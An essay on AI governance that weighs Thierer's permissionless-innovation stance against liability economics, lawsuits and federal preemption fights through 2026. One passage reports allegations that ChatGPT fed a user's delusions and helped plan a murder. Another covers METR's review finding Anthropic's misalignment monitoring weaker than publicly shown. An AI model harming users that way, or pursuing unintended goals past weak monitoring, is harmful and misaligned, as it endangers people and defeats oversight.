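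In his 2017 remarks Thierer said that "all roads lead back to soft law", because people can't agree on what counts as technological harm and because technology changes faster than legislation. He said the Obama administration had used soft law for many technologies, including driverless cars, drones, facial recognition and artificial intelligence. He suspected that many of the regulators involved would have preferred binding rules and that many of the companies would have preferred not to take part. Adapting Churchill's line about democracy, he thought soft law might be a bad way to govern technology but still better than the alternatives.

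In *Soft Law for Hard Problems*, Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer (2019) developed this into a long study of federal practice. They concluded that "for better or worse" soft law would become the norm for many technologies, and they proposed ways to limit its greatest risks. The hedge is sensible because soft law can be too coercive or too weak. An agency that controls a company's licence can make a "voluntary" guideline very hard to refuse, so that it works much like a regulation that was never formally adopted. If the agency has no such leverage, companies may sign the guideline and ignore it. Thierer's own diagram of the four responses lists "industry guidance" under anticipatory regulation and "self-regulation" under resiliency, although the same document can be both.

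The White House gave this second possibility a fairly good test when it persuaded 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple in 2024, to accept eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

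Companies scored worst on the commitment to secure model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it, since companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect. Nor does a high score prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, since it may have been planning to do the same things anyway. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the commitments or report progress to the public, and much of the wording was vague. So after more than a year, outsiders still couldn't tell how well the arrangement was working. Soft law can be quick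 and flexible, as Thierer hoped, but on this evidence it needs at least a duty to report.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

Courts can force a company to pay, which soft law by itself can't do. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the conditions under which that threat will control a risk. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a paper that the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984, compared liability with regulation on four points:

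- whether companies or officials know more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm;
- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether;
- how much each system costs to run.

Thierer's argument that regulators know too little about new technology is strong on the first point. Liability also often does well on cost, since courts have to deal only with the accidents that happen, while an inspector may have to visit everyone. Liability is weaker on the other two points.

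A precaution that would remove a risk completely is worth taking if it costs less than the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it will compare the cost with the probability multiplied by either the damage or its assets, whichever is smaller. The table applies this to a company with $1 billion in assets, assuming that it cares only about its expected costs and that a court would always hold it liable.

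| | Rare disaster | Ordinary accident |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1% | 10% |
| Damage | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $10 million |
| Company's expected payment | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost of removing the risk | $40 million | $4 million |
| Does the company pay to remove it? | No | Yes |

The company expects to pay the same $10 million in both cases, although the rare disaster does ten times as much expected harm. It spends $4 million to prevent the ordinary accident, as society would want, but skips the $40 million precaution against the disaster, even though that precaution would prevent $100 million in expected harm. The managers need not be wicked or badly informed to make this choice. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed this weakness in liability. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment proof".

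One of several replies open to a defender of Thierer is punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. These are useful when wrongdoers often escape liability. If victims of the ordinary accident sued successfully only a quarter of the time, the company's expected payment would fall to $2.5 million and it would no longer spend the $4 million. Making it pay four times the damage whenever it lost would restore the incentive, and courts can do this without any approval in advance. In the disaster, however, compensation already exceeds everything the company owns, so punitive damages would not increase what it pays.

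Insurance is a better answer to the disaster, but the company has little reason to buy enough of it. Full cover would cost at least $100 million a year if the risk were annual, and would save the company only $10 million in expected losses, because most of the money would go to victims the company couldn't have paid itself. A law could make the cover compulsory. An insurer that could check for the precaution would charge far less to a company that took it, which would make the precaution well worth its $40 million cost. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such a requirement tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful a company is, but weakens them when insurers can't. Insurers may also struggle to set a price for a new technology with no accident record.

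Compulsory insurance and minimum asset requirements are ex ante rules because a company must meet them before it starts work. A minimum asset requirement would keep out any company too small to pay for the damage it might do. Shavell warned that this could exclude some companies whose activities are worthwhile, and Thierer would no doubt add that start-ups would be excluded first. A safety standard that required the $40 million precaution would let the small company operate, provided that the regulator knew about the precaution and was right about its value.

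The case for relying on liability is good when the company can afford to pay for the harm and the victim can trace it, which is probably true of most consumer products. The case gets much weaker as the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay. Shavell himself thought existing practice was broadly rational, since liability handled typical accidents and regulation played a large part in controlling serious hazards to health and the environment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both together is generally better than choosing one. Thierer may well be right that ex post measures are "typically superior", but Shavell explains more clearly when they are not.

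### Suing the user or the platform

When a defendant can't pay, the victim can also sue someone richer who could have prevented the harm. Courts can hold an employer liable, for example, for an accident an employee causes. Online, the obvious candidate is the platform, but Thierer objects to making platforms police their users. He calls such proposals "precautionary principle thinking" and says it is "almost always better" to hold the troublemakers themselves accountable.

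This is hard to reconcile with Thierer's reliance on lawsuits elsewhere in the blueprint. The user who caused the harm may be anonymous, abroad or broke, and liability works badly in those cases. A victim told to sue such a user may end up bearing the loss.

Thierer has a good reason to treat platforms differently. A company that hosts millions of posts can't easily tell which ones are defamatory, and it gains very little from any single post. If it had to pay damages for its mistakes, it would be tempted to delete anything that drew a complaint, including a good deal of true and useful speech. Small companies might not survive the legal bills. But these arguments also show that lawsuits can discourage innovation as effectively as a licensing requirement can. Once Thierer accepts this for platforms, he can't assume that remedies applied after harm occurs place only a light burden on innovators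 elsewhere.

Thierer's answer is at least consistent about blame, since it puts liability on whoever did the wrong. By that standard, a company should be liable for its own product even if it can't be sued for what its customers say. This distinction has become important for chatbots because they write their own replies, so when one gives dangerous advice, there may be no other user to sue.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

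American courts are now dealing with that problem in a series of cases against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. California courts have combined many of the private suits into Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four complaints in the state on 14 October, adding to the dozen they had already filed there. The group expected the new cases to join the combined proceeding. Tech Justice Law (2026) said in a press release that its latest suits accused OpenAI of negligence that led to the death of a 15-year-old and to mental health harms. Another private suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him.

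State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June, eight attorneys general sued on the same day in October, and Texas has sued as well. The eight October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The examples that Bernard and Hendrix describe include a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it did not fulfil. A voluntary promise of the kind that soft law depends on has become evidence in a consumer protection case, much as Thierer's blueprint would suggest.

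These are allegations, and the courts have yet to settle most of the questions they raise. The families in the California cases will have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm, which may be hard when a person was already unwell. But Section 230 looks like a weak defence. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that courts had rejected it as a shield for chatbots, and that Character.AI, another chatbot company, had settled. A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't give other developers a ruling on what the law requires of them.

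So far the litigation supports Thierer's view that old legal principles can apply to a new technology before legislators write special rules for it. The cases also resemble the ordinary accident in the table more than the rare disaster, because each plaintiff describes a terrible but limited harm, and OpenAI is a large company that could probably pay if it lost.

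## When precaution is allowed, and the dispute over AI

Liability gives a company little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost far more than the company owns, so a policy that relies on remedies after harm occurs needs an exception for disasters. Thierer includes one in the 2016 edition, writing that at least a "light version" of the precautionary principle could be necessary when an innovation threatens "tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic harm". He calls this an anti-catastrophe principle. His two examples of things that governments sensibly restrict are uranium and bazookas.

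### Which harms qualify

A table beside that passage adds a fifth condition, that the harm be "highly probable". Thierer never says plainly whether a harm must meet all five. He reserves the principle for worst cases that "meet those criteria", which suggests it must meet them all. Three pages later he writes of "potentially immediate, irreversible, or catastrophic outcomes", and the "or" suggests that one condition might be enough.

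Thierer's own examples don't meet the strict reading. Someone who buys a bazooka will probably never fire it at anyone, and an attack with one would kill far fewer people than a year of car accidents. Governments restrict bazookas anyway, because private owners gain so little from them that even a small risk isn't worth taking.

The condition about probability is the most serious problem. Suppose a technology has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. An official who applied the condition one year at a time would never find the harm highly probable. But if the chance stays the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 9.6 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and after 69 years a catastrophe is more likely than not.

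The benefit-cost analysis that Thierer requires would count the risk in this example as 10,000 expected deaths a year, which could justify a very expensive precaution. So his table would exclude a danger that might well justify official action under his own test.

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor whom Thierer quotes, proposed an anti-catastrophe principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thought that when people can describe a catastrophe but can't say how likely it is, it can be reasonable to guard against the worst outcome, as long as the precaution does not cost too much or create comparable dangers. Thierer quotes him on those new dangers, but the table requires a harm to be highly probable, which excludes the cases for which Sunstein designed the principle. Thierer does need some threshold, since otherwise people could block any technology by imagining a catastrophe. Credible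 evidence of how the catastrophe would happen might be enough.

Thierer also thinks prudence is easier to justify for human cloning and genetic experiments, even without a risk of catastrophe, because these technologies could change what it means to be human. He says few other technologies raise that question so directly. He also objects much less to precaution when families or businesses adopt it for themselves than when officials impose it on everyone.

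### The Collingridge dilemma

Requiring harm to be immediate creates a different problem, which the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a society can easily change it but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is hard to change because people have built their lives and businesses around it. A town planning its first suburb can design it around buses or cars, but forty years later it has to live with that choice. Officials who wait until a harm is immediate will often act when the technology is hardest to control.

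Thierer replies that early control has consequences too, some of which may be catastrophic. He quotes Frank Cross of the University of Texas: "there is no such thing as a risk-free lunch". This is a good reason not to treat restriction as the safe choice. But the dilemma remains, because releasing something that nobody can withdraw also has consequences. Collingridge wanted people to keep their decisions easy to correct. That favours rules that impose little burden now and make it easier to act later, such as a duty to report accidents.

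### Thierer's advice on AI

Thierer and two co-authors extended the book's default to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a 2017 Mercatus paper. After moving to R Street, he published two papers in 2023 that dealt with the risks in more detail. In one, he recommended flexible governance, with a large role for soft law and existing legal remedies. In the other, on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), he opposed both a global AI regulator and a pause in development. He argued that many countries would refuse to join a pause and that measures against one existential risk can create others.

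In May 2024 Thierer proposed a "learning period" moratorium, during which governments would hold off on new AI rules. He put the idea to Congress the following spring in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025), a response to a request for information from a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That May he told a subcommittee that American developers risked "getting squeezed" between European regulation and the mandates of states such as California (*Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*).

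That September, Thierer (2025) set out a more detailed plan in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. He asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models, the most capable AI systems. He argued that such rules spill over state borders and that state officials lack the expertise and classified intelligence to write them well. He also wanted to stop states from requiring audits or impact assessments for algorithmic bias before anyone uses a system. States could still punish harmful uses under general laws, such as those against fraud and discrimination.

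The plan gives the federal government a larger role than the book's slogans might suggest. Thierer would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) oversee the safety of frontier models, and he said Congress could give them more authority and money. He was also open to "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules" at the federal level. When he returned to Congress in March 2026, Thierer (2026) complained in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “The Telecommunications Act of 1996”* that vague language in that law had let the FCC keep expanding its powers. CAISI could expand its powers in the same way, so by his own reasoning Congress would have to define its new authority tightly.

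Another witness at the September hearing, the law professor Neil Richards, disagreed about the states. According to StateScoop, he said that most of their AI laws so far were about consumer protection and that preempting them would be "reckless". Thierer argues that states, often described as laboratories, fail in that role when companies everywhere have to follow the strictest large state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the states as laboratories of democracy that are trying out a variety of approaches. Both views can be right, because a state can learn something useful from a law that also imposes costs on companies elsewhere.

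### Federal preemption, from the moratorium to December 2026

The first serious attempt at preemption was a provision in the House's 2025 budget bill. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, according to R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025). Thierer supported it, although his 2016 blueprint called for every technology law to expire within two years. The House passed the bill in May, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the vote to opposition from both parties.

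The White House then tried to act without a new law. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) links President Trump's December 2025 executive order to the failure of these efforts in Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes what followed.

| Date | Attempt | What it does or would do |
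|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order | Creates a task force to sue over state AI laws and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Preempts state laws on AI development for three years |
| July 2026 | Proposed FTC policy statement | Treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation |
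| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new state obligations on developers in three areas of frontier safety |

The two congressional proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on the first. Charlie Bullock, who writes on AI law, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he called it "net-negative as written" because it would displace so many state laws. The second, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

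By the end of November, Congress had passed none of this. Democrats will control the House from January, and Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one does. That is close to the opposite of what Thierer asked for, since California could still set a stricter standard. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder version based on notice to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

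Thierer may have influenced the 2025 moratorium. R Street Institute's *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* says he proposed the idea a year earlier, and he had sent it to the House committee that wrote the provision. But R Street employs him, and the order of events doesn't prove that the committee got the idea from him. His testimony in May can't have been the cause, because the committee had already put the moratorium in the bill.

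For the later attempts, the evidence shows only that other people agreed with Thierer, and many had their own reasons. Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, endorsed a moratorium after criticising his own state's law. On the day of the May hearing, the technology trade group NetChoice argued in *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation* that Congress should base AI policy on "permissionless innovation". In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, a coalition of advocacy groups asked for temporary preemption in January 2026. Industry and free-market groups would probably have lobbied for something similar if Thierer had never written about AI.

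Thierer also does not support every federal AI bill. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes him in its attack on a bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.

### Whether the state safety laws require permission

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause targets three state laws, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the laws' main requirements. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes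 effect in January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

These are ex ante rules, because a company must write its framework before anything goes wrong. But they are not permission requirements in Thierer's sense, since a developer can publish its framework and release its model without waiting for an official to judge the model safe. New York's registration system is a little closer to a permission requirement, but registration becomes a licence only if the state can refuse it. The duties to publish and report are forms of disclosure, which Thierer prefers to stricter rules, and he told Congress that federal transparency requirements might be acceptable. He objects more strongly to states imposing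 them.

In 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the Trump White House's National Economic Council, called for a real permission requirement, with oversight like the Food and Drug Administration's, under which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. Lawfare reports that other administration officials floated licensing once they saw the security risks of unrestricted releases, and that the government later shut down public access to Anthropic's Mythos model over a vulnerability. Publishing a safety framework is a light duty by comparison. It still costs money, and complying with three slightly different versions costs more than complying with one, which is the best argument for a single federal rule.

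### Who holds the evidence

Critics of a permissive default can accept all of this and still object to how Thierer assigns the burden of proof. The people who want a restriction have to show that a model is dangerous, but the developer has most of the evidence, including how the model behaved in internal tests and how often the developer's monitoring failed.

Developers may also have little reason to look hard for evidence of harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock present Thierer's approach as the case for leaving AI to the market. They reply that competition can lead companies to underinvest in safety, and that markets handle the most serious risks poorly because so much of the harm falls on outsiders.

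In October 2026, for example, the AI evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess, given in its *Review of the “Misalignment in high-stakes settings” section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the claim was right. On that evidence, nobody could have met Thierer's burden of proof for restricting the models.

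However, METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as models improve. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

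A hypothetical example shows why the doubt about methods matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is highly dangerous, and that a company's tests always clear a safe model. If the tests miss a dangerous model only one time in twenty, a clean result cuts the chance of danger to about 0.6 percent. If they miss it half the time, the chance falls only to about 5.3 percent. The company can truthfully report a clean result in both cases, and an outsider who doesn't know how often the tests miss a dangerous model can't tell which figure applies.

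Thierer could answer that this is a case for disclosure, not for making developers prove their models safe. The FRONTIER Act as introduced takes roughly that approach. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it, so the government would bear the burden of proof. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

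The bill's exception also resembles Thierer's, but it omits the probability condition in his table. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The verifier would apply a benefit-cost test, judging whether a developer had reduced such risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them. Thierer might still dislike compulsory verification, since he opposes mandatory state audits for bias. But the requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so it would exempt the small companies he worries about most.
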